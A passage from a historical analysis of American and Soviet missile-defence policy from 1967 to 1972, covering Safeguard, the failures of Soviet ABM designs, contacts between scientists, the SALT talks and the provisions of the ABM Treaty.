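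On the American theory of stability this was a real improvement, since a defence of silos protects a second strike without protecting cities. The equipment changed much less than the explanation. Kissinger compared the two plans just before the announcement:

| | Sentinel | Revised plan, March 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman silos | Some protection, with an option for more | "No real change"; fewer Sprints, better distributed |
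| Bomber bases | No significant protection from submarine missiles | Protection from submarine missiles, because radars face more directions |
| Early Chinese missiles | Complete protection | Nearly complete, but none for Alaska and Hawaii |
| Washington | Same as the rest of the country | About 20 Spartans and 50 Sprints added |
| Scope for a later defence of cities | Considerable | Less, because there are fewer radars |

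Kissinger told Nixon that he could present the system either as a defence of retaliatory forces that also helped against China, or as a defence against China that also helped protect retaliatory forces. He also reported that none of the Joint Chiefs wanted to commit yet to a significant defence of Minuteman. They wanted the option in case the Soviet Union deployed enough accurate MIRVs to threaten the silos.

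Protecting the bombers created a different danger. The president might have to authorise an officer in advance to fire nuclear interceptors, because a missile from a Soviet submarine might arrive with only three to fifteen minutes' warning. Air defence commanders may already have had similar authority, but the arrangement would still have left less time to recognise a false alarm.

### The scientists and the Senate

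Scientists testified on both sides in the spring and summer of 1969. Their best-known dispute was over how many Minuteman silos would survive a Soviet attack. George Rathjens of MIT calculated that a quarter would, even if the Soviet threat grew as fast as the Pentagon feared. Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, put the figure at about 5 percent. They disagreed about how much blast a silo could withstand and whether the Soviet Union could replace missiles that failed in flight. A professional society of operations researchers later judged Wohlstetter's calculations sounder. That did not settle the case for Safeguard, because American submarines could still retaliate if every silo was lost, and a system designed for Nike-X was not obviously suited to protecting silos.

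Wohlstetter and Rathjens both wanted a secure second strike. Wohlstetter thought the United States had to defend its missiles to keep one, while Rathjens feared that the defence would set off another round of the arms race. Hubert Humphrey, who had been Johnson's vice-president when the government chose Sentinel, took a similar view to Rathjens. In a speech that February, he argued that deployment would force Moscow to improve its missiles, and he doubted that it would help as a bargaining chip (Minnesota Historical Society, *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, 1969).

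Phillips (1969) concluded in *Ballistic Missile Defense* that the experts had influenced Safeguard's design but did little to sway Congress, where parliamentary manoeuvring decided the outcome. On 6 August Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican senator from Maine, proposed to bar all spending on Safeguard, including research. Her proposal lost by 11 votes to 89. Cooper and Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, needed her vote for their own amendment, which would allow research but not deployment. According to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, their side persuaded her to offer a new version that stopped Safeguard but permitted research on other systems.

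The Senate split 50–50 on Smith's second proposal. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, which produced the famous one-vote margin. The Cooper–Hart amendment then failed 49–51. If one senator had switched sides on Smith's proposal, the Senate would have voted to stop Safeguard, though the House was expected to support the system.

### Which American doctrine?

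Americans disagreed about missile defence, so anyone who claims that the Soviet Union adopted American doctrine has to specify whose doctrine they mean. Kissinger told Nixon that people with "at least two fundamentally different views" had united behind the revised system. Some wanted to protect the deterrent and thought that a heavy defence of cities would be costly and destabilising. Others saw the system as a first step towards limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, and fully expected to ask for more. An article that the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) published a month after McNamara's speech argued that nuclear parity would itself be unstable, because a breakthrough by either side could upset it. Soviet officials could have found as much support in American sources for defending cities as for leaving them undefended.

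Neither Johnson nor Nixon was willing to build a heavy defence of cities against the Soviet Union, at least for the time being. Soviet leaders could accept the same limit because such a defence was expensive, or because they feared American technology, even if they did not believe that defences tempt anyone to strike first.

Kissinger's paper also gave a reason for protecting Minuteman that McNamara had left out of his definitions in San Francisco. The United States planned to use some of these missiles to destroy Soviet forces and so limit damage to itself and its allies. By Schelling's test, those missiles were "bad" weapons. If the Soviet government had fully adopted Schelling's theory, it would have gone further than Washington had.

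## How Soviet policy on missile defence changed, 1967–1969

On 1 July 1968, a year after Glassboro, Kosygin announced at the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in Moscow that the Soviet Union and the United States would soon begin talks on limiting both offensive strategic weapons and ballistic missile defences. Yuri Nazarkin, a former Soviet arms negotiator who was in the audience, describes in his memoirs, *Об СНВ. Об Африке. О жизни*, the steps that led to the announcement (Nazarkin 2024).

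In January 1964 William Foster, who headed the American disarmament agency, suggested to Dobrynin that both countries give up large missile defences. Moscow was slow to respond. When the Americans asked again in 1966, Soviet officials welcomed the idea, but only alongside cuts in offensive weapons and as part of general and complete disarmament, which in practice put off any agreement. They dropped the reference to general disarmament in the first half of 1967. By the summer of 1968 the two governments disagreed only about whether the talks should also cover defences against aircraft. Johnson gave way on this because he wanted the talks to start while he was still president.

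Moscow's main condition throughout was that the talks also cover offensive weapons. The Americans had accepted this by March 1967, but the Soviet government waited more than a year after that before agreeing to talks. During that time, its missile defence programme ran into serious trouble.

| Date | Soviet missile defence programme | Diplomacy and scientific contacts |
|---|---|---|
| June 1967 | Officials criticise the designers of the Moscow system for delays and set up a commission | Kosygin refuses at Glassboro to limit defences alone |
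| July 1967 | | The physicist Andrei Sakharov urges the leadership to accept a moratorium |
| September 1967 | The commission rejects the plan for a national defence | McNamara announces Sentinel |
| December 1967 | | American and Soviet scientists meet in Moscow |
| May 1968 | The leadership orders completion of the first part of the Moscow system and appoints a chief designer for a national one | |
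| June–July 1968 | Specialists look for a new approach | Gromyko and Kosygin accept talks |
| November–December 1968 | Two expert councils reject the specialists' plan | Talks are on hold after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August |
| November 1969 | | Talks open in Helsinki |
| Winter 1969–70 | A conference of designers, officers and officials concludes that a national defence is impossible | |

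Gromyko gave the first public sign on 27 June 1968, in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. He said the government was ready to exchange views on limiting, and later reducing, strategic delivery vehicles, both offensive and defensive. He also attacked unnamed theorists who called disarmament an illusion, which suggests that people in Moscow were still arguing about it. According to Dobrynin, the Soviet government had already been debating the question at length in the summer of 1967. Some Americans thought the Soviets had been persuaded to negotiate by the US Senate's refusal to delay Sentinel, but that vote came only three days before Gromyko's speech, which left very little time to settle the question.

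### The trouble with the Moscow system

Agreeing to talk committed the Soviet Union to very little. Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, thinks decisions to build or cancel weapons reveal Soviet intentions better than official statements, because Soviet officials rarely discussed military questions in public. He reconstructs those decisions in his dissertation, *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг* (Podvig 2004).

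According to Podvig, the Soviet government had not yet decided to build a national missile defence when Kosygin argued for missile defences at Glassboro. He thinks officials had not considered how defences would affect the growth of offensive forces, and that Kosygin was repeating a general position. But Kosygin said in London that he "fully understood" this effect, which counts against Podvig's view, at least for Kosygin himself.

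The designers of the Moscow system, A-35, expected it to stop far fewer warheads than it had launchers. Their 1964 design had 128 launchers, divided equally among sixteen firing complexes. Each complex had one radar to follow the target and two to guide the interceptors, and would fire two salvos at a single incoming missile, so the whole system could stop at most sixteen warheads. The American Nike-X radars could follow many objects at once, so the United States seemed likely to build the better defence if both countries went ahead.

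Decoys and nuclear explosions made interception harder still. In 1961 and 1962 Soviet engineers set off nuclear weapons at high altitude to see whether their radars could keep tracking targets and interceptors, and found interception extremely difficult under those conditions. Their experimental system could usually pick out a warhead among the decoys of the time, but they expected decoys to improve. Soviet missile designers were improving them too, starting work on decoys and similar devices for the large SS-9 missile in 1965 and having them in service by 1967.

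In November 1965 the Defence Council, a body of the top political and military leaders, considered a plan called Avrora for defending the whole country. It was supposed to stop up to 300 warheads, each travelling with decoys. The defenders would set off a "clearing" nuclear explosion among the approaching objects, and the radars would identify the warheads by how they behaved afterwards. The council noted that the designers had not solved the decoy problem and that the system would be expensive, but the leadership told the designers to continue. Research that began in 1966 found that the method could not fully solve the problem.

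The commission that met in September 1967 rejected Avrora and two competing radar designs, none of which could separate decoys from warheads. But many designers and officers saw the rejection as a chance to start again on a large scale. In May 1968 the leadership appointed Grigory Kisunko, the chief designer of the Moscow system, to lead the work on a national defence. A month later, Gromyko offered to negotiate limits on missile defences, although the Soviet government still hoped to build a national one.

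The hope faded over the next eighteen months. A group of specialists proposed modernising the Moscow system in stages before designing a new one. Two councils rejected the proposal at the end of 1968 because it would not have dealt with decoys or a large attack. At the conference in the winter of 1969–70, the designers, the armed forces, the arms industry and the Academy of Sciences gave up on defending the whole country and approved work on a system that could intercept a single missile.

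The Moscow system shrank as well. In 1970, after the United States began to deploy MIRVs, a Soviet assessment found that A-35 could not protect the capital from even one missile carrying them. The armed forces refused to accept the system in that state and insisted that construction stop. The system ended up with eight firing complexes and 64 launchers, half the number in the 1964 design.

### What American scientists told their Soviet colleagues

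Later accounts of Glassboro credit McNamara with some of the change, though they disagree about how much. Gerard Smith, who later led the American delegation to the arms talks, believed that McNamara's arguments had made Kosygin reconsider. Dobrynin, who was there, wrote that Kosygin was just as opposed to giving up defences when he left as when he arrived, but that the discussion gave the first push towards negotiations. Nazarkin thinks the discussion mattered a good deal, partly because Kosygin's interpreter remembered Kosygin reporting it to the Politburo. In 1989 and 1990 Nazarkin looked for the Soviet record of the lunch, but the Foreign Ministry did not have one and he could not get into the Central Committee's archives.

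Scientists had been making McNamara's case since 1964. Some met their Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, an international series on nuclear dangers that began in 1957. Others belonged to the Soviet-American disarmament study group, which Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, ran with Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The group first met in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. Soviet scientists also heard the other side of the American debate from Donald Brennan, an early organiser of the group who favoured missile defences. He travelled to Moscow in September 1965 for an exchange with Millionshchikov.

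The fullest evidence of how the Soviet scientists responded comes from a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. American officials mainly hoped the meeting would nudge the Soviet government towards official talks. The American record, the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, shows that Millionshchikov proposed an agenda item on reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin". He recalled hearing Jack Ruina, an engineer from MIT, argue for a ban on defences in 1964. He said the Soviet scientists had opposed the idea then and had not thought it worth analysing. Because of their memories of the Second World War, they could not have put such a ban to the Soviet public, "let alone to ourselves".

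Millionshchikov said that his American colleagues had shifted, because they would now discuss offence and defence together, but he did not say that he had changed his own mind. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer, still held that improving defences was perfectly moral at any level of armament. He also denied that ABMs had led to MIRVs, although the American George Rathjens told him that this was already happening. Anatoly Blagonravov, a specialist in machinery, expected attackers to keep improving their missiles whatever the defender did, but conceded that defences could lead attackers to build more missiles. When Doty asked whether even a limited defence would make a small deterrent force unreliable, the physicist Lev Artsimovich replied that the Soviet side did not distinguish between thin and thick defences.

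Millionshchikov thought it too early to bring these questions to his government. He said that if he did, the leaders would examine him like a student and he would not know the answers. But senior officials sat at the back of the room. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff and a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised the arms industry. Shchukin was a lieutenant general and a deputy head of that commission, and later joined the Soviet delegation at the arms talks. The American argument had reached people with influence over Soviet policy six months before Gromyko's speech, whether or not it convinced them.

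Two political scientists have argued that such contacts changed Soviet policy. Emanuel Adler wrote in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that a community of American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control, won over their own government and then passed the theory on to Soviet experts. He was writing before historians had much access to Soviet archives, so he relied mostly on Western accounts and participants' memories. Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials from both countries, and concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that these contacts were at times crucial because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened Soviet moderates. While working on the book, he told an interviewer that the archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, 1994).

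Some Soviet scientists later gave a similar account. After President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, a committee of the Soviet Academy wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today, the committee recalled that American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that defences were futile and would only feed the arms race. The committee wanted American help against Reagan's programme, so it had reason to give the American physicists generous credit. Neither argument was that defences tempt a government to strike first.

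Sakharov doubted that Soviet delegates to Pugwash could speak freely. In 1982 he called them "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", according to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*. If he was right, what they said in 1967 is better evidence of the official line than of their own opinions. But such functionaries would also have reported what the Americans told them.

### Sakharov's letter

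Sakharov had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and could write to the leadership directly. In July 1967 he sent the Central Committee a memorandum supporting the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defence. His widow, Elena Bonner, summarises his argument in *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* (1999). He argued that a moratorium would benefit the Soviet Union as well as the United States, and could allow for small defences against one or several missiles from an outlaw regime. He also wanted a public discussion, but the Central Committee refused.

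Sakharov, a leading weapons scientist, put the case to the Soviet leadership within weeks of Glassboro, but there is little sign that his letter had any effect. He repeated his proposal the next year in an essay, *Progress, Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom*. Copies circulated in Moscow that spring, but Western newspapers published it only in July, after Gromyko's speech. Bonner knew of no evidence that it had influenced the decision to negotiate. In the essay, Sakharov called missile defences senselessly expensive and did not think they would free either country from the risk of retaliation. A Soviet leader could accept this argument about wasted money without believing that defences made war more likely.

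### Catching up in missiles

The Soviet Union had 220 intercontinental missiles in 1965, by Podvig's count. American intelligence counted about 340 launchers in the autumn of 1966, 720 a year later and 900 in September 1968. In 1969 the Soviet total passed the American figure of 1,054.

This made an American first strike much less promising. Assuming, as before, that each missile had an even chance of destroying its target, a first strike would have left about 85 Soviet launchers in 1966. By September 1968 it would have left about 410, even if the United States had fired every intercontinental missile it had. Soviet planners therefore needed defences less to protect their ability to retaliate. A freeze on missile numbers would also no longer have locked in an American lead of three to one.

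The Soviet Union added more than 500 launchers while it kept the Americans waiting, which helps explain the delay. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) suggests that Moscow entered the talks because it feared that competition in defences would make the missile race worse, but it also seems to have wanted to catch up first and then prevent the Americans from pulling ahead again.

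The Americans had two ways of doing that, MIRVs and a large missile defence. They first flight-tested their new MIRV missiles in August 1968, too late to have caused the June decision, but Moscow had known of the plans for months. The evidence that Sentinel put pressure on Moscow is weaker. Some Pentagon officials had hoped it would, but the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that in early December 1967 the Americans preparing for the scientists' meeting had seen no Soviet reaction suggesting that the Sentinel decision had made talks harder.

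### What the officers wrote, and what the diplomats said in Helsinki

Soviet officers were slower to change their published views. In February 1967 Marshal Vasily Chuikov, who ran civil defence, admitted that nothing yet could guarantee the safety of Soviet cities. Sokolovskii made a similar concession in the 1968 edition of *Military Strategy*. Both men wrote about how well missile defences worked, and neither suggested that such defences were dangerous.

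Major General V. Zemskov came closer to the American theory in a 1969 article in *Military Thought*. He wrote that the nuclear balance could break down if one side built a very effective missile defence while the other lagged far behind, and that a shift in favour of the "imperialist" countries would increase the danger of war. Podgornyy had said nothing like this in his secret article of 1961. But Zemskov saw a danger only in an American lead, so an officer could agree with him and still want the best possible defence for the Soviet Union.

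The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. In its opening statement, the Soviet delegation said that a country attacked first would still be able to strike back with crushing force, so starting a nuclear war would be "tantamount to suicide". Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, later published the passage as evidence that Moscow accepted mutual deterrence. The statement differed greatly from Sokolovskii's 1962 book. But Khrushchev had also warned of enormous casualties while praising Soviet interceptors, so a government could believe that nuclear war would be suicidal and still want a missile defence.

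According to Podvig, the Soviet delegation in Helsinki was prepared to leave ABMs unlimited, limit them or ban them completely. It cared more about American nuclear weapons based within reach of Soviet territory. The Soviets may have kept their position open to get the Americans to reveal theirs first, but a government that thought defences made war more likely is unlikely to have offered to leave them unlimited. Podvig adds that many members of the inter-agency group that prepared Soviet positions first encountered the argument that defences could be destabilising when they reviewed the results of this round. If so, they had not learned of it through more than five years of scientific contacts.

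### Which causes fit the dates

The growth of the Soviet missile force seems to best explain the decision to negotiate. Moscow put off talks while a freeze would have left it far behind, and agreed to them once it had nearly caught up. The rejection of Avrora in September 1967 probably contributed, because it made an American lead in defences more likely. The timing of the scientists' meeting that December also fits, but the Soviet participants were still defending ABMs there. The meeting probably did more to convince them that the Americans would limit offensive weapons too than to turn them against ABMs.

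Technical failure best explains why the Soviet Union gave up on a national missile defence. From September 1967 onwards, reviewers repeatedly raised the problems of decoys and large attacks. American scientists had warned about both, but Soviet engineers already had their own test results from 1961 and 1962, before Ruina made his case to Millionshchikov. American MIRVs made the problem worse, though the Soviet commission had rejected Avrora nearly a year before the first MIRV flight test.

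American influence better explains the idea that missile defences themselves make war more likely, since Soviet officials had heard it repeatedly from Americans. But there is little sign of this idea in Soviet thinking before 1969. By then the Soviet Union had as many intercontinental missiles as the United States and a missile defence that did not work, so it would have given up very little by accepting the American argument.

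## Negotiating the ABM Treaty, 1969–1972

In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed a treaty that would limit missile defences and leave offensive missiles for later. Kosygin had rejected that approach at Glassboro, where he accused the Americans of wanting it. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger now refused to limit defences unless Moscow also stopped adding missiles.

### Why the two sides changed places

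Each government wanted to limit what the other was building. In 1967 a treaty on defences alone would have required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States. By late 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States and was still adding them, while its plans for a national missile defence had collapsed. The United States had stopped adding missiles, though it was putting more warheads on them, and it planned to build up to twelve Safeguard missile defence sites. A treaty on defences alone would therefore have stopped an American programme without limiting the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles.

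At least one Soviet diplomat remembered the negotiations differently. Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* reprints his colleague Roland Timerbaev's recollection that the Americans mainly wanted to limit defences and Moscow wanted to limit offensive weapons, until they compromised in May 1971. That account fits the two sides' positions in 1967 much better than those in the American records of 1970.

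Some American officials wanted to accept the Soviet proposal, arguing that once a treaty kept defences small, neither side would feel pressure to build more missiles to get through them. This was McNamara's action-reaction argument, but Nixon and Kissinger were not willing to rely on it. Garrity and Mahan use Nixon's secret recordings in *Nixon and Arms Control* to show that the two men feared an ABM treaty would destroy congressional support for Safeguard. They worried that Moscow could then go on building its large SS-9 missiles and Washington would have nothing left to trade.

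Kissinger had also rejected Schelling's view that a secure Soviet second strike benefits both sides. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation after an American first strike more effective. He suspected that the size of that retaliation would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. His worry made sense because the United States had promised to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, to defend Western Europe. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) summarises this memorandum and 41 other documents from the negotiations.

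### From two capitals to two sites each

In April 1970 the Americans offered to let each side defend only its capital. How they came to do so is still unclear. According to Spiers (1970), in *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD*, the Pentagon had wanted in January to reaffirm all twelve Safeguard sites. The two sites Congress was paying for protected missile silos in North Dakota and Montana, and the new proposal would have banned both. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get more money for Safeguard.

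The Soviet delegation was interested almost at once. Before the end of the month, Melvin Laird, the US secretary of defence, was worrying about what would happen in Congress if the news leaked. The offer required very little of the Soviet Union, because it already had a defence around Moscow and had given up on defending the rest of the country.

The Americans spent most of the next two years trying to get away from their own proposal. The table follows the main offers.

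| Date | Proposed by | What each side could defend |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Its capital |
| August 1970 | United States, as an alternative | Nothing |
| March 1971 | United States | Four missile fields for the United States, Moscow for the Soviet Union |
| July 1971 | United States | Its capital or three missile fields |
| August 1971 | United States | Its capital or two missile fields |
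| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Its capital and one missile field |
| Early April 1972 | Soviet Union | Its capital and one missile field, plus a second field for the Soviet Union |
| Mid-April 1972 | United States | One missile field, plus either its capital or a second field |
| May 1972 | Treaty | Its capital and one missile field |
| July 1974 | Protocol | One of the two |

The March 1971 offer came from Nixon, who wanted to bring the American position "in line with our budget requests". The American delegation thought the Soviets would never accept four American sites against one Soviet site. Petr Pleshakov, a deputy minister from the Soviet electronics industry, questioned the Americans about the offer sharply but cheerfully. His colleagues asked why the Americans would not keep to defending capitals, on which the two sides had largely agreed.

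The military case for the extra sites was weak. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides reported that, against the worst Soviet threat forecast for 1979, four sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence. In August Kissinger told Harold Brown, a physicist on the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He held out for them because the administration had asked Congress to pay for them and because they put pressure on Moscow. He said of the April 1970 offer, "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA", meaning a defence of the capital.

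Brown and Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, would have preferred to ban ABMs completely, but Nixon forbade them to propose a ban again. A ban would have been the simplest way to apply McNamara's reasoning, but it would have left Nixon with nothing to show for the Senate fight over Safeguard.

Junior negotiators devised the final arrangement. In April 1972 the two delegations went skiing in Lapland, and on the flight back to Helsinki Raymond Garthoff and two Soviet colleagues worked out a formula that let each side defend its capital and one missile field, with about 100 interceptors at each. Brezhnev read the formula to Kissinger in Moscow on 22 April. Kissinger accepted it, though he was annoyed that his own delegation had reached it before he did.

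### The May 1971 understanding

On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit ABMs. They would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons "together with" concluding the ABM agreement. Kissinger and Dobrynin had worked this out in secret, without telling Smith or the secretary of state. Moscow got a separate agreement on defences in return for linking it to limits on offensive missiles, as Washington wanted.

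The link between limits on ABMs and limits on offensive weapons was looser than Nixon wanted. Kissinger had asked for the word "simultaneously" in a letter from Kosygin, but Dobrynin told him the letter already implied it and that going back to the Politburo would cause delay and bad feeling. Kissinger settled for recording the American understanding in his own memoranda. Within days the Soviet delegation said it would discuss a freeze on offensive weapons only after the ABM negotiations were finished, though the two sides could then sign both agreements together.

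The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty was permanent, but the Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for only five years. The United States kept 41 missile submarines and could have built about three more by retiring old missiles, while the Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern ones. Neither agreement limited MIRVs. The United States had proposed banning MIRV testing and deployment, which would have preserved its lead because it had already flight-tested them and the Soviet Union had not. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but would not allow the inspections needed to check factories.

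In a formal statement on 9 May 1972, Smith said that the United States would have grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits for offensive arms within five years (reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972).

### A Soviet proposal to ban national defences

On 30 November 1971, Alexander Shchukin of the Soviet delegation proposed what became the treaty's central promise, that neither side will defend its whole territory. He wanted the treaty to "exclude the possibility of the defense of the territory of the country". Four years earlier, at the scientists' meeting in Moscow, he had told the Americans that improving defences was moral at any level of armament.

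The proposal impressed Smith, who wrote to Kissinger on 8 December that it was evidence that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". Other Soviet remarks also suggested this. In the first round of talks, Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, had expressed concern that ABMs were destabilising.

Six days before Smith's message, his delegation had sent Washington a less flattering explanation. It suggested that the Soviet side might have offered a broad promise in order to avoid the detailed limits the Americans were pressing for on radars and future kinds of defence. This fits the meeting of 30 November, where Shchukin objected to "prohibiting something unknown". The promise also required Moscow to give up little, since it no longer planned a national defence.

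The Soviet Union insisted on a formal treaty limiting ABMs, and the United States gave way in January 1972. The Soviets would hardly have done so if they had expected to want a national defence soon. They probably wanted the limit to last, either because they feared missile defences in general or because they feared that American ones would eventually work.

### What the treaty says

The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972) contains all sixteen articles of the treaty. Article I bans a missile defence of the national territory and any "base for such a defense", meaning equipment that a government could quickly expand into one.

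Article III allows the two exceptions. Each side may place up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within 150 kilometres of its capital, and the same number within another circle of that radius containing missile silos. The treaty left cities outside these two areas without missile defence. If every interceptor hit its target, the two sites would stop 200 warheads, less than a tenth of the number of weapons the United States had kept on alert in 1967.

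Under the American theory of stability, the site at the missile field was harmless, but the site at the capital protected civilians as well as the leaders who would order retaliation. The capital site might also stop a small attack. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the White House prepared around the time of the Moscow summit, mention that the Soviet Union would get some defence against China, Britain and France. The treaty thus kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other, but not necessarily to other countries.

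Radars took up much of the negotiation. A large ABM radar takes years to build, whereas a factory can turn out interceptors quickly and in secret, so a country that already had the radars could break the treaty at short notice. Article VI therefore requires new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they are of little use for guiding interceptors in the interior. The two sides also agreed not to build other electronically steered radars with a "potential" above three million, except for tracking objects in space or checking compliance. Potential is the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres. A radar with an average power of 10 kilowatts and an antenna of 300 square metres would just reach the limit. In May 1972 the Soviet side tried to raise the limit to 50 million, but it accepted the lower limit shortly before the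 summit.

Article VI also forbids either side from giving air-defence missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles, or testing them for that purpose. American intelligence agencies had argued for years over whether the Soviet Tallinn system could stop ballistic missiles. Article V bans the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. It also bans launchers that can reload rapidly, which would have let a side that broke the limit of 100 interceptors fire far more than that.

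The negotiators had the most trouble with weapons that did not exist yet. Smith wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable way of countering a ballistic missile, while the Joint Chiefs opposed any restriction. In August 1971 Nixon told the delegation to seek a ban on deploying anything that did the work of interceptors, launchers or radars by other means, but to leave room for research on land-based lasers. He also told them not to discuss the subject in detail, to avoid drawing attention to American interest in it. Shchukin asked why the treaty should prohibit a new component that did the same job better and more cheaply. The Soviet side eventually accepted nearly all of the American position, but as an agreed statement outside the treaty. Under this statement, if either country created defences "based on other physical principles", the two would have to discuss and agree on limits for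 them.

Each side would use its own satellites and other instruments to check the other's compliance. Article XII forbade interfering with these instruments or hiding weapons from them. A joint commission would deal with complaints and with "possible changes in the strategic situation". Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

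Neither government built its second site. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that limited each country to one site and allowed it to switch once to the other location. The Soviet Union kept the site defending Moscow, and the United States kept the one defending its missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, until Congress closed the site down in 1975–76.

### What the preamble leaves out

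The treaty's preamble gives two reasons for limiting ABMs: it would do much to slow the competition in offensive weapons, and it would make nuclear war less likely.

The first reason is McNamara's action-reaction argument. The second could refer to Schelling's argument that defences make striking first more attractive, but the text never explains how limits would reduce the risk. A Soviet officer could have taken the second reason to mean that the treaty would prevent the United States from gaining a dangerous lead, or that less competition would mean less tension. In his letter to Nixon of 10 June, Secretary of State William Rogers only restated this part of the preamble in slightly different words (Department of State, 1972).

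The words "deterrence", "retaliation" and "stability" do not appear in the treaty. Article I leaves most of both populations exposed, but the text does not mention this, let alone describe it as desirable. Smith's statement of 9 May comes closest in the negotiating record to the American theory. In it he called for reducing threats to the survivability of "our respective strategic retaliatory forces". He presented this as the American delegation's belief, and attributed to the Soviet delegation only the view that the talks would remain unfinished without fuller limits on offensive arms.

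### What each government said at home

On 15 June 1972 Nixon told members of five congressional committees that he was not asking them to accept the agreements on "blind faith", and referred their questions to Kissinger, according to the Nixon Foundation's *6 15 1972 RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011). Kissinger argued that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". Some officials had used the same reasoning a year earlier to support a treaty on ABMs alone, but he and Nixon had refused to rely on it. Kissinger may have believed that the incentive would weaken, but not that this would be enough to stop the Soviet Union from building missiles.

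The briefing notes give more practical reasons. They state that "we could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances", and that even the plan for four sites had support mainly as a bargaining chip. The Soviet Union was producing both missiles and defences, while the United States could not compete in numbers of missiles until 1978. Limiting Soviet defences would also ensure that American warheads could get through. The notes present the agreement on offensive arms as interrupting Soviet programmes without affecting American ones, above all the MIRV programme.

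McNamara had justified MIRVs partly as insurance against a large Soviet defence, which the treaty now ruled out. If the administration had let the preamble guide its policy, it would have had a reason to slow the MIRV programme. Under the plans in the notes, Minuteman III would instead raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100, and the United States could add nearly 1,000 more if the Soviet Union deployed many MIRVs of its own.

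American military leaders supported the treaty on conditions. Laird, the Joint Chiefs and the delegation had all acknowledged that the agreements were unsatisfactory by themselves, according to a critique republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). In their testimony, the Joint Chiefs asked for vigorous research, new strategic weapons and better intelligence on Soviet compliance. Laird told senators that he could not support the agreements unless Congress also paid for a new missile submarine and the B-1 bomber. On 3 August the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

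Tigay found that the Soviet newspapers *Pravda* and *Izvestiia* celebrated the treaty above all for its equality, as Soviet negotiators had done in private, and presented it as a success for Lenin's foreign policy of peace. Equality with the United States was a real achievement for a country that had been so far behind in 1966, but it has no bearing on whether defences are dangerous.

The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet considered the treaty on 29 September. A newsreel summary, CSDF's *Daily News / A Chronicle of the day №39-1972* (1972), lists the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, among the speakers. As *Pravda* reported the next day, Grechko assured the Presidium that the treaty put no limits on research and experimental work aimed at defending the country against nuclear missiles. This was not quite accurate, since Article V bans even developing or testing mobile and space-based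 systems. He may have been reassuring his own officers, much as Laird and the Joint Chiefs reassured senators with promises of new weapons. But an officer who believed that defending the country made war more likely would have had no obvious reason to want that research to succeed.

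## Shared doctrine or converging interests: the evidence since 1972

Both explanations fit the signing of the ABM Treaty, but a government that believed in mutual vulnerability would have behaved differently afterwards from one that had signed for practical reasons.

| After 1972 | Shared doctrine predicts | Converging interests predict |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive forces | Missiles that can survive an attack, and few that can destroy the rival's silos | Whatever each side is good at building |
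| Missile defence research | Enough to avoid a nasty surprise | As much as the budget allows, in case something works |
| Civil defence | Very little | As much as might save lives |
| A new defensive technology | Both sides keep to the limit, including the side that is ahead | The side that is ahead questions the limit, and the side that is behind defends it |

Some behaviour is consistent with both shared doctrine and converging interests. For example, any government that feared an attack would protect its own missiles, whether or not it agreed with Schelling. If a government could threaten its rival's missiles but chose not to, that would be stronger evidence of shared doctrine.

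### Garthoff and Pipes

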